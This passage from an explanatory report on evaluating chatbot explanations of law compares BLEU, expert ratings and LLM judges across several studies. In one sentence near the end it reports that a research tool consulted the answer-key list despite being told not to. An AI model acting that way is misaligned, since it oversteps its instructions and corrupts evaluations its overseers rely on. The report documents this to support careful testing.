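| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 38.6 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 35.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 38.7 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 32.1 | 3.1 |

The advocates clearly preferred GPT-4o mini. Qwen2.5-7B scored highest on most of the automatic measures, and its BLEU score was more than twice GPT-4o mini's, but the advocates gave it the lowest mark for linking the facts to the outcome. Someone choosing a model by BLEU would therefore have picked Qwen2.5-7B despite its weaker reasoning.

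The comparison was somewhat unfair to the automatic measures, because the system puts its explanations under fixed headings and the reference texts have a different form. The advocates also judged usefulness to lawyers, not laypeople. But explanations for laypeople also differ in form from textbooks, so the same difficulty would arise.

Enguehard and colleagues found similar results when they compared automatic scores with lawyers' ratings of how relevant and complete answers about contracts were. On their own company's questions, the overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE had correlations with the lawyers' ratings of between 0.05 and 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their own method, which split answers into claims and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, reached 0.37. On a public set of contracts, the correlations were 0.14 to 0.25 for the overlap scores and 0.35 for their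 method. Splitting an answer into claims therefore helps, but a correlation of 0.37 is much too weak for a program to replace the lawyer. In Nagl's review, the evidence was also against grading by similarity to a reference text on six of eight requirements for a good grading method, including validity and fair treatment of alternative answers.

### Two comparisons with expert literature

Very few studies have compared a model's legal work with a particular expert text. *Reading law with ChatGPT* (Akman, 2024) used *Reading Law*, a 2012 book by the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and the legal lexicographer Bryan Garner that sets out 57 canons, or principles for interpreting legal texts. Akman took the 14 canons that concern context, such as the principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one, and adapted 20 short problems, mostly from the book's examples. In 2023 and 2024,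 he gave them to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5.

Akman concluded that ChatGPT was "exceptionally successful" at taking the canons into account. Some of the answers support him. In one case, a law allowed a tenant to be evicted if an "occupant" had been charged with a drug offence in the home, and it defined "occupant" to include anyone the tenant had let in. ChatGPT relied on this definition instead of the everyday meaning, as the court had done.

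Akman was the only judge and had no list of key points, and he sometimes gave credit for things that do not appear in the answers he printed. In one problem, an old law makes it a crime for a married person to "marry" someone else. The second marriage would be invalid, so "marry" has to mean "go through a marriage ceremony". Akman praises ChatGPT for noticing this, but the printed answer explains only that bigamy is generally illegal. In another problem, two neighbouring sections made the same act of maiming a horse both a serious and a minor crime. According to the canon of interpretation, neither section should apply. ChatGPT did not mention this and said that the result depended on which of the two crimes the man had intended, although both crimes consisted of the same act. A checker with a list of key points would have marked the book's main point as missing in both cases.

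Some problems also revealed much of the answer. Two named the canon the court had applied and asked whether its decision was justifiable. In a few cases, including one about rent, the court had decided differently from ChatGPT, and Akman thought the court was wrong. He acknowledges that one or two examples per canon are too few. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the study is now more useful as a lesson in method than as evidence about chatbots.

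In *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation*, Prior, Wais and Grabmair (2025) tried to have models write the expert text itself. They collected 4,555 rulings in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice cited the Civil Code, and chose four heavily cited provisions, on good faith, damages for breach of duty, unjust enrichment and liability for wrongful harm. Between 260 and 509 rulings cited each provision. GPT-4o summarised every paragraph of the court's reasoning and extracted keywords, and software grouped paragraphs with similar keywords. A model then wrote a heading and a section for each group, and four models each merged the sections into a commentary.

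A member of the team with legal training rated the commentaries from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one. GPT-4.5-preview averaged 4.4, o3 4.2, GPT-4.1 3.6 and GPT-4o 3.0. The best models scored well, but four of the five criteria concerned matters such as whether the headings fitted the text and whether the sections were in a sensible order. The fifth was whether the cited rulings supported the statements attached to them, and no model averaged more than 3.75 on it. The rater did not mark the commentaries against a list of key points from a printed commentary, so the ratings do not measure how much of the law the models left out.

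The team also compared the texts more generally with traditional commentaries. The models reproduced much of the usual structure, but none of their commentaries weighed competing interpretations, which is a large part of what lawyers use commentaries for. This is partly because the models had only court rulings to work from and no academic literature.

Prior and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Christoph Engel and Johannes Kruse, who had GPT-4 write a commentary on the right to freedom of assembly from 125 rulings of the Federal Constitutional Court. The commentary cost about $33 to produce and cited far more decisions than five leading commentaries, but it missed some changes in legal doctrine. A commentary on English law with the same fault might present the old *Ghosh* test of dishonesty as current law.

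A generated commentary could help a checker find relevant rulings, provided the checker reads them. It would be a poor reference account, because a chatbot's explanation might agree with it only because both had made the same mistake. It would also be least available for rarely cited provisions, where a checker needs it most. Half of the Civil Code's provisions appear in three or fewer of the 4,555 rulings, but the method groups at least 20 similar extracts to produce a single section.

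## Grading by experts and by other models

Lawyers' time is expensive, so researchers often have a language model grade the explanations instead. How reliable its grades are depends on how closely they match those of experts, who often disagree with each other.

### Marking one answer or choosing between two

A grader can mark an explanation against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached, or choose the better of two explanations. The weighted key points in the textbook comparison are a rubric. A rubric shows what is wrong with an explanation and whether it is good enough to use, but it covers only the faults its author thought of. A grader choosing between two explanations can also consider merits and faults that nobody foresaw, which suits questions with no single right answer. However, the choice does not show whether either explanation is good. A grader will still choose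 one of two explanations of theft even if both leave out section 2 of the Theft Act.

The two methods can give different results for the same answers. In *Beyond Case Law*, GPT-4o used both to judge answers about Korean fire-safety law. When the researchers gave a small Korean model, Exaone 3.5 7.8B, the relevant provisions, the share of its answers that GPT-4o marked correct rose from 14.0% to 47.3%, but the share that GPT-4o preferred to the official answer fell from 15.1% to 13.5%. The official answers were hard to beat, so the second measure had little room to improve. Still, someone who saw only the preferences would have concluded that supplying the law made no difference.

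### What law professors preferred

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had 16 US contract law professors choose between answers without knowing who or what wrote them. All 16 taught from the same casebook, a textbook built around court decisions. The professors submitted questions like those students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40, ten each on the content of cases and codes, legal doctrine, invented situations, and policy.

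Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written, spending about three minutes on each, usually without looking anything up. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 40 questions from memory. NotebookLM, a Google product that runs largely on the same model, answered them with access to the casebook. Both had instructions to write about 90 words per answer. In August 2025 the professors made 2,918 choices, each for the answer they would rather give to a student.

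The models' answers won about 75% of their comparisons with professors' answers, and the rate was similar for all four kinds of question. Every professor preferred the models' answers overall, choosing them at least 56% of the time. Individual professors' answers won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the models' answers.

The professors could also flag an answer as harmful, meaning it would hinder a student's learning. On average, 3.53% of the professors who read a model's answer flagged it, compared with 12.06% for an answer by a colleague. The rates for individual professors' answers ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

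The time limit put the professors at a disadvantage, since they would presumably have written better answers with an hour and a library. The study therefore shows that the models beat an expert's quick reply, which is a lower standard than a textbook. Excluding the few answers on subjects the professors did not teach or had to research barely changed the results.

Giving NotebookLM the casebook brought no clear gain. It won only 40% of its direct comparisons with Gemini, and 42% on questions that the casebook could answer. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini was already good at first-year contract law, or that NotebookLM had trouble finding the relevant passages in the long chapters. The first explanation would not hold for an obscure or recently amended statute, so the result is not a reason to stop giving models the text of the law.

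Longer answers won more often, while answers with a higher Flesch reading-ease score won less often. The published coefficients imply that, between two otherwise similar answers, one that was a standard deviation longer would win about 65% of the time, and one that was a standard deviation easier to read would win about 43% of the time. These are correlations, and the harder answers may have won because they were more precise. Differences in length and style explained only part of the models' lead. Still, the professors were choosing for law students, who can handle dense prose better than most laypeople. Training a chatbot on such choices might make its explanations harder for laypeople to follow.

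The study is encouraging for laypeople because it suggests that a current chatbot can probably give a short explanation of a well-known rule at least as well as a professor answering without preparation. But the professors wrote the questions, and only two of the 40 were labelled "false premise", whereas laypeople often ask questions that rest on a mistake. Several questions concerned the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states have adopted, but much of the rest concerned law made by courts. "Harmful" meant harmful to a student's learning, not to a reader's money or liberty, and graders can prefer an answer that is incorrect.

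In the study, professors flagged about one in eight of their colleagues' answers, so a single expert's quick answer is a poor reference for grading a chatbot.

### Agreement beyond chance

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard. When two professors saw the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a fellow professor, they made the same choice about 65% of the time for doctrine and invented situations, 68% for cases and codes, and 77% for policy. Most of this agreement could have arisen by chance. If two professors each picked Gemini's answer at random 76% of the time, its actual win rate, they would agree about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²).

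The researchers compared agreement with the lowest level arithmetically possible given Gemini's win rate, which is a more forgiving benchmark than chance. Their evidence for a shared standard is therefore weak for doctrine and invented situations, though stronger for policy. Better evidence comes from a separate finding that professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over a model's if other professors had also rated that answer highly.

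Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Beyond Case Law* provides the figures for a worked example, and its material is unusually close to explanations of statutes. It uses 876 questions that people sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency through a government website, and the agency's official answers, which cite the relevant provisions.

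One person asked how to measure the floor area that determines whether a storey counts as "windowless", which can make sprinklers compulsory. The storey had an open-air corridor, and the question was whether to measure to the corridor's outer edge or only to the inner wall. For the method, the fire-safety decree refers to a decree under the Building Act, which measures from the centre lines of the walls. The official answer applies that rule. A model given only the fire-safety decree would not have the rule needed to answer the question.

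GPT-4o compared each answer with the official one and marked it correct or incorrect. To check its grading, two of the researchers, who were not legal specialists, marked GPT-4o's own answers by hand, relying on the official answers and the relevant provisions.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
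| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The observed agreement is 61.2% + 27.1%, or 88.3%. The chance agreement is the product of the two totals for "correct" plus the product of the two totals for "incorrect": 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553. Kappa is then (0.883 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. The two humans agreed with each other more closely, with a kappa of 0.88.

This judge erred on the strict side, which kappa does not show. It rejected 15% of the answers that the humans accepted but accepted only 3% of those they rejected. The humans agreed with 99% of its acceptances but only 72% of its rejections.

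Some of the disagreements may be the humans' mistakes. One person asked whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could be exempt from needing fire detectors. According to the official answer, the ramp might fall under the exemption for places with an outside airflow, and the person should consult the local fire station. GPT-4o instead listed eight kinds of exempt place, including bathrooms and foundries. The judge rejected this answer and the humans accepted it. The judge's verdict seems at least as reasonable, because a layperson would not learn from the list which exemption might cover the ramp.

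In another case, a military unit did not know when its building had been approved for use, the date that sets the deadline for a first inspection. The official answer was to ask the Ministry of National Defense, while the model suggested the fire service. The judge model accepted the model's answer, but the human graders rejected it. The paper first criticises the model's answer as too imprecise and later defends it as equivalent to the official one.

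### Tests of model judges

Salinas and colleagues also tested Llama-4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, as a judge that chooses between two answers. It matched the majority of the other professors as often as the most typical professor did. This is limited evidence that Maverick judges well, because a judge that always preferred model-written answers would also have matched the majority in most comparisons with a professor's answer. The researchers then used Maverick to compare more systems. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, and every AI system did better than the professors on average.

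Marking is harder to test, because experts give different marks to the same answer. One solution is Calderon, Reichart and Dror's alternative annotator test. It leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the grading model's marks or that expert's marks are closer to those of the remaining experts. The grading model passes if it does at least as well as half of the experts, within a margin the researchers choose in advance.

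The best result for model judges comes from *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which collected 340 law exams from the University of Zurich. Three experts with Swiss law degrees independently marked 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their marks differed by almost two points on average, with a correlation of 0.70. The comparison left out each expert in turn and tested whether that expert's mark or the model's was closer to the average of the other two. The model's mark was closer for 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, so it beat all three experts without any allowance in its favour.

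This judge was more elaborate than most. It used the lowest of three marks, from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, which offset any one model's tendency to mark too high. Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, had repeatedly revised the instructions until they were satisfied with the marks. The judge also had the professor's model answer to each question. The experts' disagreements helped it too, since a judge that marks consistently can easily come closer to the average than a human whose marking is erratic.

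*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results with German law. In German law exams, students must name the relevant provision, define its elements, apply each element to the facts and reach a conclusion. The 100-point rubric follows these steps, with up to 20 points for the correct result, 15 each for legal knowledge and application to the facts, and only two for matters such as citation style.

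Human reviewers marked 45 solutions to 15 exam problems. Fifteen came from people working without AI, 15 from people using it, and 15 from models alone. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing its source, and the person who wrote the problem marked the solution separately, knowing its source. On average, the highest and lowest of the three blind marks were 24 points apart. GPT-5.4-mini was the main judge.

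| Comparison | Written by people, with or without AI (30) | Written by models (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reviewers' average mark | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average distance from the reviewers' average mark | 10.8 points | 13.1 points |
| Share of reviewers it could replace, judged by the other reviewers' marks | 60% | 0% |
| Share of reviewers it could replace, judged by the problem author's marks | 60% | 0% |

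The judge therefore met the standard for replacing a reviewer on solutions written by people but not on those written by models, which are the ones that matter for checking chatbots. The zeros overstate this failure, because the judge had to meet the standard with statistical confidence and each of the five reviewers had marked only about nine model-written solutions. Calderon recommends 50 to 100. On model-written solutions, the judge's mark was at least as close to the problem author's as a reviewer's mark was in about 47% of comparisons, compared with 55% for solutions written by people.

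Small numbers may not be the whole explanation, because all six judges that Nagl and colleagues tested did worse on the model-written solutions. One plausible reason is that the faults in these solutions can be hard to spot. Weaker models in particular tended to write well-organised solutions that relied on the wrong provisions. The pass on the other solutions is also uncertain, since it depended on three of only five reviewers, and the researchers call it only "a promising direction".

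The six judges ranked the 12 AI systems in nearly the same order but differed greatly on how many solutions deserved to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 58% and Qwen3.5-397B passed 88%. On the model-written solutions that people had also marked, Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks averaged 18 points higher than the human reviewers'. A model judge can therefore be a good guide to which of two chatbots explains the law better, even if its marks don't reliably show whether either is good enough.

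Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) reach the most negative conclusion in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, the 2025 exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a judgment on a set of facts, under the same time limits as the human candidates. The official examiners marked the written work, and no model passed that part.

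GPT-4o also marked written judgments, using eight criteria from the examiners' documents. The use of legal provisions and the analysis of the facts were worth 30 points each. GPT-4o's marks often differed from the committee's, and Karp and colleagues conclude that models cannot yet replace independent examiners. The exam had only one written case, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often a model would misgrade answers in general.

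### Why the results differ

In the Swiss, German and Korean studies, the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer. In the Polish study, the judge, GPT-4o, apparently received only the criteria and the text to be marked. One criterion was whether the judgment relied on provisions that exist and apply to the case. GPT-4o could check this only from its own memory of Polish procurement law, so errors or gaps in that memory could make its marks wrong.

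The two judges also faced different human standards. The Swiss judge had to come closer to an average than a single expert did, which was easier because the experts disagreed. The Polish judge had to match the decision of an official committee. Karp and colleagues argue that legal work calls for answers that are "always correct" rather than correct on average. Even the Swiss result would be inadequate by that standard, because a judge can be closer to the average than each expert and still miss the one wrong deadline in a hundred explanations.

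Whether a person or a model wrote the answers cannot fully explain the difference from the German result. The Swiss collection contains no student answers, so the 50 answers in that test were apparently all written by models, and the judge still passed. Combining three models helped, since Fan and colleagues found that taking the lowest of several models' marks consistently improved the judging. But some single models, including GPT-4o, also beat the experts, so the carefully revised instructions and the larger number of answers per expert probably explain much of the difference.

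### How to divide the work

Experts should write the list of key points, or at least approve it, and decide which errors make an explanation fail. A mistake in the list would affect every later mark. Experts should also mark a sample of explanations independently before any model does. If the kappa between two experts is low, the criteria probably need rewriting, and a model's agreement with either expert would be little evidence that it marks well.

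A model judge can then mark the remaining explanations against the reference account. It is best at ranking several versions of an explanation and finding the ones that need an expert's attention. Suppose an advice charity has 1,000 explanations to check and a judge that performs exactly like the one in the Korean study. The judge would reject 379, including 108 acceptable ones, and accept 621, including nine wrong ones. Experts who read only the rejected explanations would read 38% of the total, including 271 of the 280 wrong ones.

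The nine faulty explanations that the judge accepts could include the most dangerous errors. Experts should therefore check every claim about a deadline, an entitlement or criminal liability, even in explanations the judge has accepted. A small random sample of the accepted explanations is not enough to measure the problem, because a sample of 100 would have about a one-in-five chance of containing none of the nine.

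A more efficient check is to plant known errors in good explanations and count how many the judge catches. The charity could delete an exception, change "may" to "must", or replace the *Ivey* test of dishonesty with the older *Ghosh* test. The DeepSeek judge that gave high marks to sentences with an invented legal duty would have done badly on this check. The charity should repeat the check whenever it changes the judge's instructions, and also at regular intervals, because a developer can alter a model without changing its name.

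## What a textbook comparison cannot show

Even a grader that catches every planted error only compares the explanation with the reference account. If that account is outdated, mistaken or incomplete, the grader will reproduce its faults and can mark a correct explanation wrong.

### Old editions

Suppose a checker in 2026 uses a 2016 criminal law textbook, which gives the *Ghosh* test of dishonesty. A chatbot correctly explains that, since *Ivey*, people can be dishonest without realising that others would consider them dishonest. The checker marks this claim as contradicted. If the test of dishonesty is a key point with a weight of 2 out of 15, an otherwise perfect explanation scores 13/15, or 87%, for coverage. The explanation also fails overall, because the supposed error affects whether some people are guilty.

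An explanation that gave the *Ghosh* test would score 100% and pass, although a finder who relied on it could be convicted. The verdict on each explanation depends on the age of the book:

| Textbook from | Explanation with the *Ghosh* test | Explanation with the *Ivey* test |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Supported | Contradicted |
| 2019 | Doubtful, because the Supreme Court had rejected the test | Probably right, but not yet strictly binding in criminal cases |
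| 2022 | Contradicted | Supported |

Using the current edition solves most of this problem. Authors usually give the date up to which they have covered the law, often in the preface, so the checker needs to look only for later changes. The checker needs to do this even where the textbook and the explanation agree, because a model trained on older books may well repeat the same outdated law.

The checker should therefore search for later decisions on every vague term in the provision. The National Archives publishes many recent judgments of the higher courts in England and Wales for free. A layperson who finds *Ivey* may still not see that it changed the law, because it was a civil case about a card game.

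### A textbook that disagrees with the court

Scalia and Garner (2012), in *Reading Law*, use a New York rent dispute to illustrate the principle that courts should give effect to every word of a legal text. The city's rent stabilisation rules limit rent increases but exempt apartments used "exclusively" for professional or other nonresidential purposes. In the book's account, 52 physicians practised in apartments where they also lived, and their landlords began charging market rents. The Appellate Division, an intermediate appeal court, allowed this. Scalia and Garner argue that it wrongly ignored the word "exclusively".

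Akman turned this account into a question about a Dr Watson and some colleagues, and asked ChatGPT whether they could win. It replied that they might, if they showed they still used the apartments as their main homes. Akman called the court's reasoning flawed and praised ChatGPT's "masterful" detection of how much the word "exclusively" mattered. However, he had put that word in quotation marks in the prompt, which gave ChatGPT a strong hint.

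The doctors in the real case lost, and the court's opinions show that their dispute differed from the one in the book. In *Abright v. Shapiro* (1983), the New York Appellate Division recorded that every lease was "for professional use only" and that the building was zoned for homes. The city had told the landlords in 1981 that the doctors' offices were unlawful, and the landlords had told the doctors to close them or leave. In January 1982, 35 of the doctors sued for rent-stabilised leases and refunds. The court described their claim to live in the apartments as "almost pro forma", but left it to a trial to establish how they actually used the apartments.

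The decision that Scalia and Garner criticise, the New York Appellate Division's *Abright v. Shapiro*, came 11 years later, in 1994. The doctors relied on the "exclusively" provision, but the court held that it did not apply to them because it had taken effect on 1 May 1987, more than five years after they sued. Scalia and Garner leave out this ground and quote only the court's next remark, that rent stabilisation was not meant to spare people from paying market rent for their offices if they could afford it. The court also found that two doctors had switched to mostly residential use too late, and cancelled an order giving them leases. It issued a further decision in the case in 1995.

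The book's criticism therefore misses the main reason for the decision, though the same court did use a looser test in another case. In *Gallin v. Mendelson* (1989), the New York Appellate Division denied protection to apartments used "primarily" for professional purposes, without mentioning the provision that had said "exclusively" since 1987. Applying the stricter word might not have changed the result, since none of the apartments seems to have had a full kitchen and the building's superintendent had never known any of the tenants to stay overnight.

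Judge Richard Posner complained more broadly that the book often describes courts as deciding cases on one principle of interpretation when they relied on several considerations. At Garner's request, Hirsch investigated this accusation in *Hirsch Report*. The rent case fits Posner's description, but one case cannot show that the accusation is fair in general.

ChatGPT's answer would be more useful to a tenant whose dispute began after 1987. The Habitat Group warns landlords that an apartment may still be rent-stabilised if the tenant does not use it only for professional purposes. Akman's prompt left out the date, the leases and the zoning, so agreement with the book is little evidence that the answer was right for any particular person.

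Courts sometimes accept academic criticism of their decisions, as the House of Lords did after Glanville Williams's article on criminal attempts. Until they do, the law they apply is the law a reader will face. The list of key points should therefore separate what a court decided from what the textbook author thinks it should have decided. For any key point that depends on a case, the checker should also read the decision itself. This takes time and some skill, and reading one decision won't show whether a later court departed from it.

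### Experts who grade the same answer differently

Qualified people can disagree about how bad an omission is even when they have the same law, reference answer and instructions. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models scored 15 exam answers on a 10-point scale. For a question about a company director's authority, the right conclusion depended on an exception in section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. Three answers reached that conclusion but cited only the general rule in section 1023.

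The official marking rules allow 7 or 8 points for a correct conclusion with good reasoning and at most 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning. They do not specify which range applies when an answer leaves out a decisive section. The table gives the marks from the examiners and from the three models the researchers studied most closely.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
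|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A's marks on the other 12 answers averaged 5.5, compared with 6.3 for B and 6.1 for C, so A was not simply a harsh marker. All three models also identified the missing section every time, and differed from A only in how serious they rated the omission.

Across the full panel, 22 of the 26 models averaged at least 5 on these three answers, in or near the range that B and C used. "Near" is loose here, because the three models in the table averaged 5.9, a full point below B and C, though they were much further from A. Three of the remaining four models fell between the two ranges. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with an average of 2.3, but it did not stay within A's range.

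The study is too small to show how common the minority view is among Thai examiners, because only one examiner held it and the split concerned three answers to one question. The examiners disagreed about marking, not about what the law means. But anyone checking explanations faces the same decision whenever an explanation reaches the right result without the exception that produces it. The lenient mark is defensible when the answer only has to cover one person's settled facts. As an explanation of the provision, such an answer seems closer to A's mark, because readers would not know what to look for if their facts were slightly different.

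The agreement among the models could easily mislead a checker. Over all 15 answers, the three models in the table scored 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the examiners scored 0.36. Without the three disputed answers, the models scored 0.79 and the examiners 0.73. The models looked more consistent mainly because none of them gave the minority view. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a model judge for its agreement with a panel of experts tends to favor one that follows the majority.

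Experts can prevent much of this disagreement by deciding, before they mark anything, how many marks to deduct for a missing exception. Where they still disagree, they should report each mark separately rather than only an average. The first answer's average of 5.3 does not reflect any of the three examiners' opinions.

### Gaps in the reference account

An expert account can also omit existing law. West Virginia lets officials recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from a person's unemployment benefit. When Afane and colleagues rechecked the US Department of Labor's comparison of state laws, they found that its lawyers had missed this provision. Anyone checking a chatbot's answer against that comparison would have marked a correct warning about the deduction as wrong.

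The largest group of omissions concerned whether a state can excuse people from repaying benefits they received by mistake. The recheck found provisions the Department had missed on nine of the 31 test questions for Michigan, and none for Arizona or Kentucky. States often express the same idea in different words, or put it in a definition or a cross-reference, so a lawyer searching for the usual phrase can miss it.

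Other expert lists have similar gaps. In *What Is the Law?*, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) searched the United States Code for criminal offences using STARA, the research system that later found the Department's omissions. STARA identified 1,983 provisions, compared with 1,469 on the fullest earlier list, which researchers had compiled by searching for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". It also identified 6,814 sections that require reports to Congress, while the official list had 1,449.

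Some of these finds may be wrong. Surani and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 results from each search and found that 98% of the criminal provisions and 96% of the reporting requirements were right. With samples this small, the true error rate could be about 10%. Even at that rate, and even if every error were among the 514 new criminal provisions, about 300 of those provisions would be real. Surani and colleagues also corrected their initial count of 2,305 criminal provisions because they had counted some twice.

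STARA is a specialised system that examines thousands of provisions one by one, so its success is no reason to trust an ordinary chatbot over an expert. A textbook chapter on theft is also much less likely to have such gaps than a survey of 50 state codes, because generations of lawyers and students have used it. Gaps are more likely in a textbook's account of a provision that few people have written about.

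When an explanation and its reference account disagree, the checker should read the statute before marking the explanation wrong. This will not expose an error that both contain. Afane and colleagues concentrated on the questions where STARA and the Department disagreed, so they may have missed mistakes that both made. Checking the statute for a random sample of the points on which the explanation and the reference agree would catch some shared errors.

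### Answers from memory

A model may also agree with a textbook because it was trained on it. Akman describes his prompts as "very close adaptations" of problems in *Reading Law*, which came out more than a decade before his tests. ChatGPT may have been trained on the book, reviews of it or the cases it discusses. Replacing the doctors' names with Dr Watson does not rule this out, because the facts and the decisive word stayed the same. Memorization probably doesn't explain all his results, though, since ChatGPT missed the book's main point in the problems about bigamy and the maimed horse.

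A correct explanation of section 1 of the Theft Act is just as useful to a reader if the model recalled it from its training data, but it is then little evidence of how well the model would explain an obscure provision.

One way to test this is to change the facts. In the season-ticket example, the borrower could instead return a one-year ticket after a week, with most of its value left, which is not equivalent to an outright taking. The tester could then ask about an expired gym pass, where the same reasoning should apply as for the expired ticket. A model that has learned the rule in section 6 should get both questions right, while one that has merely linked season tickets with theft is likely to get the first wrong.

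Recent amendments provide another test. The tester picks a provision that changed after the model's training ended, supplies the new text and asks a question whose answer differs between the old and new versions. If the model gives the old answer, it is probably relying on memory. If no amendment is suitable, the tester can invent one, such as a version of section 4(3) under which picking wild mushrooms for sale is not stealing. Simpson and colleagues also avoided the problem of memory by using an invented spacecraft Act.

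The Thai examiners wrote new exam questions and reference answers for the study, so no model could have been trained on them. Eight models averaged 13.1 points out of 30, slightly above the 12.0 average of 42 law students and practitioners. However, this comparison cannot separate the effect of new questions from the difficulty of Thai law.

A wrong answer to a changed question does not prove that the model relied on memory, because the new version may be harder. Someone also has to work out the new correct answer without the textbook. Even if the questions are kept out of the training data, a model that can search the web may find the answers online. Surani and colleagues discarded some runs of OpenAI's Deep Research tool because it had consulted the list they were using as the answer key, although they had told it not to.

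### Readers and facts outside the textbook

Textbook authors write mainly for lawyers and law students. A comparison with their work can show that an explanation contains the right test of dishonesty, but not that a layperson could use it. An advice charity can test whether laypeople can use it by asking five clients to apply the explanation to a new case, such as a wallet left in a taxi. Five clients are too few to measure how many people would misunderstand the explanation, but they may be enough to reveal a confusing sentence.

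Many minor statutes and local rules have no textbook. For most UK government Acts since 1999, the department responsible has published explanatory notes, which describe each section in fairly plain language. These notes are a reasonable substitute when an Act is new, but departments generally do not revise them when courts interpret the Act or Parliament amends it. Older Acts, such as the Theft Act, have no notes.

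Textbooks don't cover the reader's own facts either, such as the unpaid repair bill in the dispute over the car at the garage. Asking the chatbot which facts would change its answer may bring up such a fact, but this won't help if the model omits the decisive fact or the reader doesn't know it.

### What a reader without a textbook can check

The invented explanation of theft in the marked example contains errors about the owner's permission and about finders. A layperson can check that explanation in four ways without a textbook.

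Readers should also check the current official text on legislation.gov.uk, including any notice of changes not yet made to the text. Section 2 of the Theft Act protects a finder only if they believe that reasonable steps would not reveal the owner. Someone holding a ringing phone can see that the explanation left out this condition. But the official text does not include court decisions such as *Gomez*, on the owner's permission, or *Ivey*, on dishonesty.

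**Official guidance can supply the case law that is missing from the Act.** The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, publishes the guidance on theft that its prosecutors use, including the current test of dishonesty. Such guidance does not bind a court, and it may simplify the law or be out of date. The Department of Labor's tables, which were also official, had more than a hundred gaps.

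The reader can look for exceptions by searching the whole Act for words such as "unless", "except", "subject to" and "does not apply", and by reading the sections on either side of the one cited. Searching for "unless" finds the exception for people who pick mushrooms to sell, but misses the protection for honest finders, because section 2 lists when an appropriation is "not to be regarded as dishonest". The reader can also ask the chatbot to list every exception with its section number, then check each section. Neither method will find exceptions in other Acts or those created by the courts.

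A reader can ask the model again in a new conversation. The second question should be neutral and leave out the first answer, since a model may agree with whatever it is shown. If the two answers differ, the reader at least knows which sentence to look up in the Act.

A tool can give the same answer twice and still be wrong. Afane and colleagues asked Westlaw's tool 24 questions in two different ways, and it answered "yes" to every question both times. Seven of the 24 answers were wrong each time, for an accuracy of 71%. The Lexis+ tool changed half its answers on the second attempt, but its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%, higher than Westlaw's.
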